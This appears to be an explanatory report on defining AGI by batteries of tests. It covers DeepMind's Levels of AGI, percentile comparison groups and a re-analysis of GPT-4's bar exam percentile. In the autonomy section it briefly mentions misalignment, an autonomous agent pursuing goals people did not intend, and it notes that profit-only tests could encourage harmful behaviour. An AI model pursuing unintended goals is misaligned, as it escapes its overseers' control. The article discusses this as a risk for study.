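# Defining AGI by Performance on Batteries of Tests

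## What it means to define AGI by a set of tests

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI systems whose abilities are about as broad as a person's, unlike systems that do a single thing, such as play chess. Researchers, companies and journalists use the term constantly but disagree about when it applies. Some proposals try to settle this by giving a system a large set of tests, comparing its results with those of people, and calling it AGI if it does well enough. The proposals differ on which tests to use, which people to compare with, and how well a system must do.

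These choices can decide whether a system counts as AGI. When OpenAI released its model Astra on September 3, 2026, the company said that AGI might be imminent or already here. Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that by some older definitions machines reached AGI several years ago, while by others they still lack essential faculties. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks the first large language models already qualified, because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, disagrees about the same kind of system, because he thinks a truly intelligent one would not need to read the entire internet first.

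### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper on how new technologies could upset the military balance. Gubrud meant machines that would match or outdo the brain in "complexity and speed", reason with general knowledge, and stand in for a human mind in almost any industrial or military operation, such as running a mine or a factory, piloting an airplane, analyzing intelligence or planning a battle. The machines had to be able to replace people at this work, but they did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain.

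A different group popularized the term. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad, human-level abilities, provisionally titled "Real AI". Goertzel thought that title too controversial and emailed friends for a better one. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel dates this to "2002 or so" in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, gives 2001 and adds that Legg did not know of Gubrud's paper. Goertzel liked the echo of the "g factor", the general mental ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure, but had doubts about the word "general", since any real system will be better at some kinds of problem than at others.

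The book described AGI as AI with some self-understanding and self-control that can solve a variety of complex problems and learn to solve new ones. Legg and Goertzel popularized a version among computer scientists that, unlike the book's, refers to people. It defines AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024) observe in *Position* that this wording leaves open two questions, "what tasks?" and "which people?"

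It isn't obvious which tasks the tests should cover or how well a system must do them. People multiply numbers, console friends, learn card games and read maps, and nobody has a complete list of what they can do. Some people can also read an X-ray or translate Portuguese poetry, but most cannot. The standard may be fairly low if it is an average adult's performance on everyday tasks, but no human has ever matched the best specialist on every task. A definition by tests has to specify both the tasks and the standard before anyone can use it to judge a system.

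### The vocabulary of measurement

A battery is a set of tests whose results an examiner interprets together. In many countries the driving test is a small battery, with a theory paper, an eyesight check and a drive on public roads. The set may be fixed, or its designers may keep adding tests.

An operational definition is a rule for deciding by measurement whether a word applies. For example, a school that sends home any child with a fever might define a fever as a reading of 38 °C or more on an ear thermometer. Teachers then don't have to argue about whether a child feels hot. The drawback is that a child at 37.9 °C stays in class, and another brand of thermometer might have shown 38 °C for the same child.

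A construct is a property that testers want to measure but cannot observe directly. *Defining Intelligence* (Gignac and Szodorai, 2024) describes it as a concept for some aspect of mind or behaviour that observers have to infer from patterns in thoughts, feelings and actions. One of the paper's examples is anxiety, which observers infer from signs such as tension, worried thoughts and bodily arousal. Intelligence is also a construct, as are narrower properties such as reasoning.

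Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a test score as a measure of the construct it is meant to measure. The idea grew out of an American Psychological Association committee that worked from 1950 to 1954 on what test makers should investigate before publishing a test. Its classic statement is *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), which distinguishes it from cases where the tester can check scores against an independent measure. For example, an employer can test applicants, hire them, and later correlate their scores with their sales. Anxiety and intelligence have no such independent measure, so the tester must combine many pieces of indirect evidence.

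A mathematics exam full of long word problems shows how such a case can fail. A pupil who has just moved to the country may score badly because of weak mathematics or weak command of the language, and no one can tell which from the score alone. The psychologist Samuel Messick later argued that validity is a property of how a score is interpreted, not of the test itself. The same exam can justify a conclusion about native speakers but not about newcomers, and an AI system differs from the pupils the exam was written for much more than a newcomer does.

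A percentile is the percentage of a comparison group that a score exceeds, and the comparison group is the people whose scores the examiner compares with the test taker's. A girl at the 80th percentile for height is taller than 80% of girls her age, but she may be at only the 20th percentile on her basketball team. Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon built this kind of comparison into the scale they devised for French schoolchildren in 1905. According to *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012), the scale came with norms for each age, so an examiner could compare a child's performance with that of other children.

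### From a score to a verdict

Suppose a system answers 46 out of 50 algebra word problems correctly and does similarly well on several other tests, and someone concludes that it is AGI. That conclusion rests on four inferences, each of which needs its own assumption: from the items to the task, from the task to an ability, from a list of abilities to general intelligence, and from general intelligence to a cut-off.

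Generalizing from 50 items to the whole task of solving algebra word problems means assuming that the items are a fair sample of such problems and that the system had not seen them before. A score of 46 out of 50 is 92%, and if the items are a random sample, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 81% to 97%. If the system saw the problems and their answers during training, the interval is meaningless. Burnell and colleagues recommend private test items for this reason. They also warn that quirks of format, such as multiple choice, can raise or lower scores, and that a generative model can produce very different results when it repeats the same task. Testers know how to deal with these difficulties by writing new items, varying the format and running the test many times.

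The move from a task to an ability is harder to justify. It assumes that the system solved the algebra problems using a broader ability, such as quantitative reasoning, that would also help it with untested tasks. A computer program from 2003 shows how this inference can fail. With about 960 lines of code and a list of 25,143 words, it beat the human average of 100 on some IQ tests. Dowe and Hernandez-Orallo (2012) explain in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* that the programmers had noticed that most questions came in a few formats, such as filling in a missing number, and wrote code for several of them. The program could not hold a conversation or plan a journey, as a person with the same score could.

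Ernest Davis, a computer scientist writing for the OECD, explains that designers of human tests assume test takers share the basic features of human intelligence, so they don't need to check for them. Today's language models are far more complex than a 960-line program, and it is implausible that their results on thousands of varied tasks all come from tricks of this kind. But the assumption that they share those basic features still needs evidence for each ability, and a high score on a human test does not provide it by itself.

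Defining general intelligence in terms of abilities requires a complete list of abilities and a rule for combining them. Psychologists have argued about the list for over a century. Charles Spearman held that intelligence is one underlying capacity, g, which would mean that a few well-chosen tests could reveal most of it. Louis Thurstone held that it consists in being able to solve a broad range of problems, from verbal analogies to recalling digits, so a battery that omits any ability would measure intelligence incompletely. Adams and colleagues note that a person's skills in different domains correlate to some extent, though large differences are not unusual. This correlation is found in people, and machines may not show the same one. Burnell and colleagues hypothesize that their own list is complete.

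The rule for combining scores can matter just as much. A system that scores 100 on nine abilities and 0 on the tenth looks nearly general if its overall score is the average, 90, and badly deficient if it is the minimum, 0.

Finally, someone has to choose a cut-off, which assumes that some point on the scale deserves the name AGI. The measurements don't determine that point, just as a thermometer reading doesn't determine what temperature counts as a fever. "The human level is an arbitrary point," Goertzel told Musser. The designers of a scheme may well have good reasons for their cut-off, such as that a system above it could take over most office work, but those reasons come from outside the tests.

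Strong evidence for one of these inferences does little to support the others. A thousand new algebra problems would narrow the interval of 81% to 97% to a few percentage points, but would not help show whether the list of abilities is complete.

### Two forerunners and three current schemes

The idea of defining machine intelligence by a battery of tests is older than language models. In 1973 the AI pioneer Allen Newell suggested building a single program that could take a standard intelligence test. Bringsjord (2011), in *Psychometric artificial intelligence*, revived this proposal as an ancestor of the approach. Bringsjord and Schimanski (2003), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, had already turned it into a definition. Their first version counted an agent as intelligent if and only if it excels at all established, validated tests of intelligence. They found this too narrow, and redefined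 the field of AI, under the name "psychometric AI", as the attempt to build systems with at least solid performance on all such tests of intelligence and mental ability, including tests of creativity and mechanical skill. They also built PERI, a robot with a camera and a mechanical arm, and set it to work on the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a widely used battery. PERI could solve the subtest in which the test taker arranges blocks to match a pattern, and it finished a harder commercial block puzzle in seconds, where a clever person might need half an hour. But it used an algorithm that its makers had written for block puzzles, which is the same weakness as in the 960-line IQ program. Bringsjord and Schimanski saw the problem and aimed to have PERI solve tests it had never seen. They were also confident that an agent able to pass the established tests would be capable of many higher-level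 feats as a side effect. They offered little evidence for this inference from task to ability beyond the tests' standing among psychologists. They also did not say how good "solid" performance has to be, or compared with whom.

Nils Nilsson, another early leader of the field, took the tasks from the labour market instead. In 2005 Nilsson proposed replacing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, with an "employment test". AI programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and progress is measured by the fraction of those jobs that machines can perform acceptably. Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* reproduces the sample list, which includes meeting planner, roofer's helper, computer programmer, dishwasher, paralegal and marriage counselor. To colleagues who might object that nobody will ever automate all of those, Nilsson replied, "Just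 what do you think human-level AI means?" The test is attractive because it judges machines directly by the tasks they perform, without relying on constructs such as reasoning or memory. But the fraction of jobs is not obviously a measure of generality, since a thousand special-purpose machines could together reach the same figure as one versatile system. The abstract that Adams and colleagues quote makes plain that Nilsson wanted the versatile system, one that people could teach any of thousands of jobs. Davis adds that a new technology often transforms a whole process instead of doing what the people in it used to do, so the list of human jobs may be a poor guide to what machines are useful for.

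Adams and colleagues, who drew up a roadmap for AGI after a workshop in 2009, adopted Nilsson's goal partly because they thought human intelligence was too varied for a comprehensive, fine-grained measure of AGI to be practically possible. Three more recent schemes attempt something close to such a measure. Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI, which Morris and colleagues proposed in 2023 and revised in 2025, grades a system by how well it performs compared with people and over how wide a range of tasks. The AGI Score, which Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and co-authors published in October 2025, divides general intelligence into ten equally weighted abilities and adds a system's results into a single percentage. DeepMind's cognitive framework, which Burnell and colleagues published in March 2026, also has ten categories, but it places the system among a sample of adults in each category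 and gives no total.

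## Depth and breadth in DeepMind's Levels of AGI

Levels of AGI rates AI systems on two scales, performance (depth) and generality (breadth). Generality is the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given standard. A chess engine has great depth but hardly any breadth, while early chatbots handled many tasks poorly. Morris and colleagues developed this scheme by reviewing nine earlier definitions of AGI and taking what seemed worth keeping from each.

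### Six principles from nine definitions

Three of the nine definitions are about whether a machine thinks or resembles a mind. Morris and colleagues consider one of these, the Turing test, insufficient because people are easy to fool and language models already pass some versions. The philosopher John Searle used "strong AI" for the idea that a suitably programmed computer really is a mind, but scientists have no agreed way to tell whether a machine is conscious. Gubrud's definition required the complexity and speed of a brain, yet language models have become useful without learning the way people do. The first principle is therefore that a definition should concern capabilities and not processes, so a machine can be AGI without being conscious or thinking as humans do.

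The second principle is that AGI requires both generality and performance. Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that language models were already AGI, since they could discuss a wide range of topics in several languages and pick up tasks from a few examples. Morris and colleagues agree that generality is important, but reply that a model that can write code or do mathematics without being reliably correct does not perform well enough. The principle also excludes AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which does that one task better than the world's top scientists but does nothing else.

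Under the third principle, AGI must be able to do cognitive and metacognitive tasks, but need not be able to do physical ones. Metacognitive tasks involve managing one's own thinking, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. Murray Shanahan, a cognitive roboticist, had made the ability to learn tasks central to AGI, and the psychologist Gary Marcus had required flexibility and resourcefulness. Marcus also proposed five trial tasks, including understanding a novel and cooking in an arbitrary kitchen. Morris and colleagues thought that failing some of these might rule a system out as AGI, but that passing all five might not be enough to qualify it.

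OpenAI's charter defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Economic value is measurable, but Morris and colleagues object that a system may have to be in use before its value can be measured. An AI may be able to diagnose patients, for example, even if the law forbids it to practise medicine. Their fourth principle is therefore to judge a system's potential, not its deployment, so a system that no one outside a laboratory has used could qualify. They also doubt that economic value covers all of intelligence, since it captures artistic creativity and emotional intelligence only indirectly.

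The fifth principle is ecological validity, meaning that test tasks should resemble things people do and value in real life. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, had suggested giving an AI $100,000 and seeing whether it could make $1 million in a few months. Morris and colleagues liked that the task was long and realistic, but they considered the test too narrow and worried that rewarding profit alone could encourage harmful behaviour. Realistic tasks are also harder to score than multiple-choice exams, because they often need a human judge instead of an answer key.

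Finally, "Levels of AGI" recommends defining a series of levels, like the levels of driving automation, instead of a single threshold. This lets rival definitions fit on one scale. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition corresponds to the lowest AI level, "Emerging". Those of Legg, Shanahan and Suleyman fit best at the next level, "Competent", and OpenAI's is two levels above that. People who disagree about whether AGI has arrived may therefore agree about what current systems can do.

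### The table of levels

The scheme has six levels of performance and two of generality. A narrow system does a clearly defined task or set of tasks, while a general one does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones. Morris and colleagues say their placement of the example systems is approximate.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
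| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software, compilers | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, a simple rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, IBM's Watson; language models on some tasks | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly; the image generators Imagen and DALL-E 2 | None yet |
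| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | The chess machine Deep Blue; AlphaGo, which plays Go | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than 100% of humans | AlphaFold; the game-playing programs AlphaZero and Stockfish | None yet; the name would be artificial superintelligence |

The September 2025 revision renamed Level 4 from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional", which Morris and colleagues thought described the level better. The criterion remained the 99th percentile, which the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of the earlier version also gives for "Virtuoso". From Level 2 upwards, the percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's English writing is compared with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English.

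Level 0 does not really belong on a performance scale. A pocket calculator beats every human at arithmetic, and Musser uses it as an example of a superhuman but narrow machine. It meets the table's criterion for Level 5, so it should be listed there with AlphaFold. It is instead at Level 0 because of the kind of thing it is, which is hard to reconcile with the principle of ignoring processes.

Level 1, "Emerging", causes more trouble in practice because it is so wide that a system could improve enormously without leaving it. There is no level between "somewhat better than an unskilled human" and the median skilled adult, so Level 1 presumably includes everything from a system that writes code slightly better than someone who has never programmed to one nearly as good as a typical programmer.

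The generality scale is even coarser, with only two values. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) proposes replacing it with a graded scale. A survey of the field, *Defining AI Agents* (2026), describes the replacement as having five levels, based on the number and diversity of the tasks an agent has mastered. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) makes a smaller change, adding a "Broad" column between "Narrow" and "General" for systems that handle diverse, complex tasks across several domains. Either version would help describe a system that does, say, all of a lawyer's desk work and little else, but a finer scale requires more decisions about how many tasks are enough for each level.

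Morris and colleagues have a separate scale for autonomy, which is how much people let a system do by itself. At Level 0, a person does everything. At Level 1, the AI is a tool for small sub-tasks, such as a grammar checker. At Level 2, it is a consultant that does substantial work when asked, such as summarizing documents. At Level 3, it is an equal collaborator, at Level 4 it is an expert that leads the work with human guidance, and at Level 5 it is a fully autonomous agent. Better performance and wider generality make higher autonomy possible, but people may still choose less. For example, someone learning to drive may need a car without automation even when self-driving cars are common. Morris and colleagues expect Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI to work well as a consultant, but they expect full autonomy to require Exceptional AGI or superintelligence. The risks also change with autonomy,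 from people losing skills because they over-rely on tools to misalignment, in which an autonomous agent pursues goals that people did not intend.

### How a system gets its rating

A system's rating is the minimum performance it reaches on most tasks. To be Competent AGI, it must do at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, though it may be Expert or even Superhuman on some of them.

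Suppose a system is tested on ten tasks. It outscores 99% of skilled adults on three of them, 60% on five and 20% on two, so it is at least Competent on eight tasks and at least Expert on three. If "most" means more than half, it is Competent AGI. If "most" means nine out of ten, it is only Emerging AGI because of the two weak tasks. Its average percentile, about 64, does not affect either rating. Raising the three best results from the 99th percentile to a level no human can match would not change them either, because a rating depends only on how many tasks reach the threshold.

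Morris and colleagues applied this rule to the chatbots of September 2023. They judged ChatGPT, Bard and Llama 2 to be Competent at some tasks, such as writing short essays and simple code, but only Emerging at most others, including mathematics and tasks that required factual accuracy. This made them Emerging AGI overall. Morris and colleagues did not run a battery of tests, but their rating would have been hard to dispute at the time. Chatbots often made up facts and did poorly at mathematics, and a great many tasks require one or the other.

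The same chatbots appear twice in the table, as Emerging AGI overall and as Competent narrow AI for the tasks they do well. Some readers have mistaken the second entry for the overall rating. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that Morris and colleagues put current systems at "Competent" narrow AI and not at any level of genuine AGI, whereas Kasirzadeh and Gabriel correctly give the rating as Emerging AGI. To prevent this confusion, Morris and colleagues suggest that developers publish each model's full mix of levels in its documentation. They also think the mix matters for safety, since a system that learned chemical engineering before ethical reasoning could be dangerous at a level where another system was not.

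The rating of DALL-E 2 exposes a conflict between two of the paper's principles. "Levels of AGI" lists it as Expert in its table because it makes better pictures than most people can draw, although it often got the number of fingers on a hand wrong. This comparison is looser than the table requires, since most people are not skilled at drawing. The paper adds that DALL-E 2 may be only Competent in practice, because ordinary users struggle to write prompts that bring out its best work. The Expert rating follows from the principle of judging potential, and the Competent rating from the principle of ecological validity, which according to the paper calls for tests that approximate performance in use.

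### Ratings of newer systems

The 2025 revision did not update the ratings. It still contains the judgement dated September 2023, and the newest general system in its table is the December 2023 Gemini model. In a later DeepMind framework, Burnell and colleagues, three of whom co-wrote the Levels paper, describe the Levels as a first step and plot results only for hypothetical systems.

The closest thing to a newer verdict from the original group is in *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), another DeepMind paper; Legg and Allan Dafoe co-wrote both. It uses "AGI" to mean Competent AGI and describes current models as "already superhuman in many respects (but not yet general enough)". The revised text mentions AI-generated proofs from autumn 2026, so the judgement applies to recent models. Genewein and colleagues do not say which tasks the models still fail, or how many,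 because they consider such detailed questions beyond the paper's scope.

Legg has also rejected the claim that AGI arrived with Astra. According to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese account of a Financial Times report, he thinks Astra falls short of OpenAI's own definition. That doesn't settle Astra's level in the table, since OpenAI's definition corresponds to Exceptional AGI and a system could miss it while being Competent or even Expert. Legg's forecast of a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028 is more informative. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* explains minimal AGI as an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, which seems no harder than matching the median skilled adult on most tasks. Since Legg gives only even odds of reaching that by 2028, he presumably does not think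 Competent AGI is already here.

Benjamin Todd, a writer outside DeepMind, compared the models of early 2026 with the Levels in *Do we already have AGI?* and agreed that they were not yet Competent AGI. He considered them superhuman at reading and recalling text and expert at coding tasks that take several hours. But he thought they were worse than almost all humans at organizing anything that took more than a couple of days, navigating by sight, dealing with people trying to cheat them, and knowing how confident to be in a statement. A list of strengths and weaknesses like this is more useful than a bare label because readers can check each item again when a new model appears.

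Some of the items may already be out of date. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results on unfamiliar game-like environments in which the player gets no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal. Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. Morris and colleagues consider the ability to learn new skills essential to generality, so this is evidence about the part of their definition that chatbots once seemed least likely to meet. It is uncertain how far this evidence extends. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* points out that Astra loses what it learns when the session ends, unlike a person who learns a game.

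Forrester, a consultancy, nevertheless calls Astra "competent AGI". The label looks like the one in the table but comes from a different scheme, in which a competent AGI works within a specific domain under close supervision. Morris and colleagues would probably class a system limited to that as narrow.

Published benchmark results do not settle the matter either. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) collects Astra's scores, including 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. The first is almost certainly higher than the median mathematician's score would be. Judging the other two requires knowing how skilled adults score on the same items. Astra's AutomationBench score would be above the median if skilled adults typically score 30%, but far below it if they typically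 score 90%. AGI Society adds that nobody has directly evaluated Astra on some of the other proposed dimensions of general intelligence.

Emerging AGI is still the most defensible rating for the models of early 2026, given the ordinary tasks that Todd lists. The evidence for Astra is more mixed. Astra is well above the Competent threshold on much of mathematics and on learning new games, but probably below it on work that depends on remembering what happened last month. On many other tasks, it has not been measured against skilled adults. Whether Astra reaches the threshold on "most cognitive tasks" depends on which tasks count, and the Levels do not list them.

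### Which tasks, and how many

Morris and colleagues explicitly leave three questions open, namely which tasks make up the test of generality, what share of them a system must pass, and whether some, such as metacognitive tasks, should be compulsory. They do not propose a benchmark, because they think building one is too complex and needs people from many organizations and disciplines.

"Levels of AGI" describes a benchmark that would cover language, mathematics, spatial reasoning, social skills, creativity and learning, with some open-ended tasks that need human judges. Its metacognitive tests would check whether a system knows when to ask for help and whether it can model what other people are thinking. The paper proposes using categories from psychology only after checking that the tests suit machines. It leans towards including dangerous abilities, such as deception, because most of these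 also have good uses, but would test them in isolation from the outside world.

Since nobody can list everything that a general intelligence could do, Morris and colleagues want a "living benchmark", to which testers keep adding tasks by some agreed procedure. This makes sense, because developers can train for a fixed list. But it also means that a system's rating can fall while the system stays the same. Suppose a system passes 85 tasks out of 100, and testers then look for its weaknesses and add 40 tasks that it fails. Its score drops from 85% to 61%. Morris and colleagues expect that at some point the remaining failures will be so specialized that they hardly matter in practice. That is plausible, and if testers searched for a long time without finding ordinary tasks that a system fails, that would be good evidence of generality, but a percentage score would not show how hard they had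 searched.

"Levels of AGI" gives more than one answer about what share of tasks a system must pass. In one place, it says that a system that passes "the majority" of the benchmark has the corresponding level of generality for practical purposes. A few lines later, it says the share will be "a very high percentage" but probably not 100%, without settling on a figure such as 90%. It also says that finding tasks that people can typically do and a system cannot is enough to show that the system is *not* an AGI at a given level. Taken literally, the first rule would count a system that passes 80% of the benchmark as AGI, but the last would rule it out for a handful of ordinary failures. The last rule may have been meant more loosely, since the paper also says that individual people have uneven abilities and are still generally intelligent.

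Even if "most" were defined as an exact percentage of tasks, whether a system met the standard would depend on how the testers divided abilities into tasks. A benchmark might have ten domains with one task each. A system that reaches the Competent level in every domain except spatial reasoning would pass 90% of the tasks, which almost anyone would call "most". The testers might then replace the single spatial reasoning task with ten, such as reading a floor plan, following a map and judging whether a sofa will fit through a door. If the system failed all ten, it would pass 9 of the 19 tasks, or 47%, which is no longer most of them.

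With *m* tasks in the failed domain, the system passes 9/(9 + *m*) of all tasks, which is 90% for one task, 50% for nine, and 47% for ten. If the testers instead split a domain that the system passes, such as writing, into ten tasks that it also passes, the same system would score 18 out of 19, or 95%.

Testers would need to agree on what a domain is before they could give every domain the same number of tasks. Burnell and colleagues find many useful benchmarks for problem solving, perception and world knowledge, but large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Pooling existing tests would therefore give little weight to several of the abilities that Morris and colleagues care most about.

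One way to avoid this problem is to set a separate standard for each family of tasks. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) scores a system in each family by its worst result on any battery in that family, and requires it to clear a threshold in every family to reach a level. Under this rule, the system in the example fails spatial reasoning whether that family contains one test or ten, so splitting the family into more tests doesn't change the result. But the rule is harsh, because a system can fail on a single badly designed battery even if it does well on all the others. The result also still depends on which families are on the list. Morris and colleagues consider making a few tasks compulsory, which would work in a similar way for those tasks and leave the rest to be counted.

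Another option is to weight tasks instead of counting them. Legg and Marcus Hutter devised a theoretical measure of intelligence, which Genewein and colleagues use as inspiration. It averages a system's performance over every task that a computer could in principle pose, with more weight on simpler tasks, meaning those that a shorter program can specify. This removes the need to choose a list, but no one can run all those tests, and how simple a task is to specify has little to do with whether people care about it. Testers could instead weight each task by the time people spend on it. Splitting a task into ten parts would then leave its total weight unchanged, because the parts would share its hours. But people spend almost none of their time proving new theorems, so a system that could do it would get almost no credit.

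## Human percentiles and the choice of comparison group

Levels of AGI defines most of its levels as percentiles, and DeepMind's later cognitive framework also reports results as percentiles. A percentile is easy to understand, but it leaves out much of what a test can show about a system. It can also change a great deal when the examiner compares the system with a different group of people.

### What a rank leaves out

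A percentile shows what share of people a system outscores, but not by how much. On many tests, scores follow a bell curve, with most people near the middle, so a system there can overtake many people with a small improvement. Moving from the 50th to the 60th percentile takes about a quarter of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how spread out scores are. Moving from the 90th to the 99th, the step from Expert to Exceptional, takes slightly more than one standard deviation. The second improvement is about four times as large, but the system overtakes slightly fewer people.

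A high rank also doesn't imply that a system does the task well. Most adults cannot juggle four balls at all, so a robot that manages two throws before dropping the balls might be at the 95th percentile.

The opposite happens on tasks that almost everyone can do. Suppose 95 people out of 100 correctly name every object in a set of 20 photographs. A system that names 19 of them is right 95% of the time but is no higher than the 5th percentile. A system that names all 20 is no higher either, because it only ties with the other 95 people. Burnell and colleagues want a battery to include tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, and they would rank a system by the percentage of people it outperforms. They would combine the tasks within each ability before ranking anyone, which helps because the harder tasks would separate people who tie on the easy ones.

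Percentiles also cannot distinguish between systems that beat every human. Two chess programs that never lose to a human have the same percentile even if one always beats the other. To compare them, testers need another measure, such as the programs' results against each other.

Showing that a system beats everyone is also hard. If it outscores all 20 people in a random sample, up to 14% of the population could still outscore it, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% requires outscoring everyone in a random sample of 299. Burnell and colleagues consider requiring a system to match the best person in the sample on every ability, but note that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. The maximum depends on one person's score and tends to rise as the sample grows.

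### Whom the schemes compare with

Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 adults know Portuguese. A translation system that is better than 10 of those 50 is also better than the 950 who know none, so it is at the 96th percentile of all adults. Among adults who know Portuguese, it is only at the 20th percentile.

Morris and colleagues compare systems only with skilled adults at the middle levels, so the translation system would not count as Expert merely by outperforming the majority of people, who know no Portuguese. But the comparison then depends on who counts as skilled. For chess, the group could be everyone who knows the rules or only tournament players, and the median tournament player is much stronger.

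The comparison group also changes from task to task. A system has to match the median translator at translating, the median programmer at programming and the median radiologist at reading X-rays. Hardly anyone belongs to all three groups, so a system that met this standard on most skilled tasks would have a range of skills that no single person has.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, set out to avoid this. Their standard is the versatility and proficiency of "a well-educated adult", and they say explicitly that they do not mean the combined knowledge and skills of all well-educated people. But they did not recruit a sample of well-educated adults and test them. The standard comes from many separate cut-offs, which refer to different people:

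- On Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test in which people complete visual patterns, a system gets partial credit from the 50th percentile of a human population and full credit from the 90th.
- In science, it needs the top score of 5 on Advanced Placement exams, which American high school students take after college-level courses. Hendrycks and colleagues say a 5 often corresponds to about the 80th percentile of test takers.
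- On tests of speed, it has to match the average well-educated adult.

A system that scored 100% would therefore be average in some respects and in the top tenth in others. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that this score represents a "highly proficient" individual who has mastered everything on the list, rather than anyone with a college degree. That is a legitimate target, but "well-educated adult" is a misleading name for it, since many graduates would score lower.

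Burnell and colleagues specify their comparison group most clearly, proposing a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education (a high school diploma in the United States). They want a broad sample to capture the range of human ability, but they also want people whose abilities have had time to develop through schooling. Testers would still have to decide whether the sample should represent one country or the whole world. But the proposal is specific enough for two teams to recruit similar groups, which they could not do from the phrase "well-educated adult".

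This group would be easy to beat on specialized tasks. Few people with a high school diploma can read an X-ray, so a system could score far above the median and still be useless to a hospital. Burnell and colleagues intend the sample for broad abilities such as memory and attention, which it suits because everyone has them to some degree.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

GPT-4's bar exam score shows how much the choice of comparison group can change a percentile. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had scored in around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated version of the Uniform Bar Exam, the exam that law graduates in many American states take to qualify as lawyers. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) accepted the reported score of 298 out of 400 for the sake of argument and asked which test takers it would beat.

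The organization that writes the exam does not publish percentiles, and OpenAI did not say where its figure came from. The researchers who ran the simulated exam said in a footnote that they used a chart from a recent sitting. Martínez found that percentiles differed widely between charts from Illinois, whose own exam was similar at the time. On the February 2019 chart, a score of 300 was at the 90th percentile. But most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they tend to score much lower than July test-takers. On a July chart, GPT-4's score was at about the 68th percentile.

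Even in July, about 23% of candidates nationally are retaking the exam. No chart covers first-time candidates alone, so Martínez estimated their scores. He assumed the scores follow a bell curve, took the mean, 287.6, from official data, and calculated the spread from the passing score and pass rate in New York. By this estimate, GPT-4 scored at the 62nd percentile of first-time candidates.

The last comparison group was people who passed the bar exam, since those who fail do not become lawyers. About 31% of first-time candidates score below 270, the most common passing mark. GPT-4 beat 62% of all first-time candidates, including that 31%, so it beat (62 − 31)/(100 − 31), or 45%, of those who passed. Martínez's abstract gives 48%, the value in his table for a score of 300.

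| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

Under the criteria in Levels of AGI, the same exam score would put GPT-4 on the edge of Expert when compared with February candidates, at Competent when compared with July candidates, and below Competent when compared with those who passed. According to Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*, Martínez thought the most accurate comparison was with first-time candidates, or with people who passed if the percentile is meant to compare GPT-4 with actual lawyers. Levels of AGI specifies a comparison with adults who have the relevant skill, which also supports using those who passed.

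VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the original researchers reject Martínez's conclusion. The figures for first-time candidates and for those who passed depend on his assumptions about how scores are distributed, but the fall from about the 90th to the 68th percentile does not, because both numbers come from published charts.

Martínez found another reason the essay column is the least reliable: the lawyers who graded GPT-4's essays had not reported using an official rubric or having any training as bar examiners. The multiple-choice score was more reliable. When he repeated that part, GPT-4 answered 75.6% of the questions correctly, almost exactly the original figure. He also found that replacing a bare instruction to answer the question with a detailed prompt that included worked examples raised accuracy from 70.9% to 79.5%, which moved GPT-4 from the 70th to the 95th percentile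 of July candidates.

GPT-4 is now far behind the best models, and the choice of comparison group matters less for systems that do very well. Martínez estimates that a score of 350 would be above the 99th percentile of February candidates and at the 94th percentile of those who passed. The choice matters most for systems near the middle of the human range, where the line between Emerging and Competent falls.

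### How testers measure people

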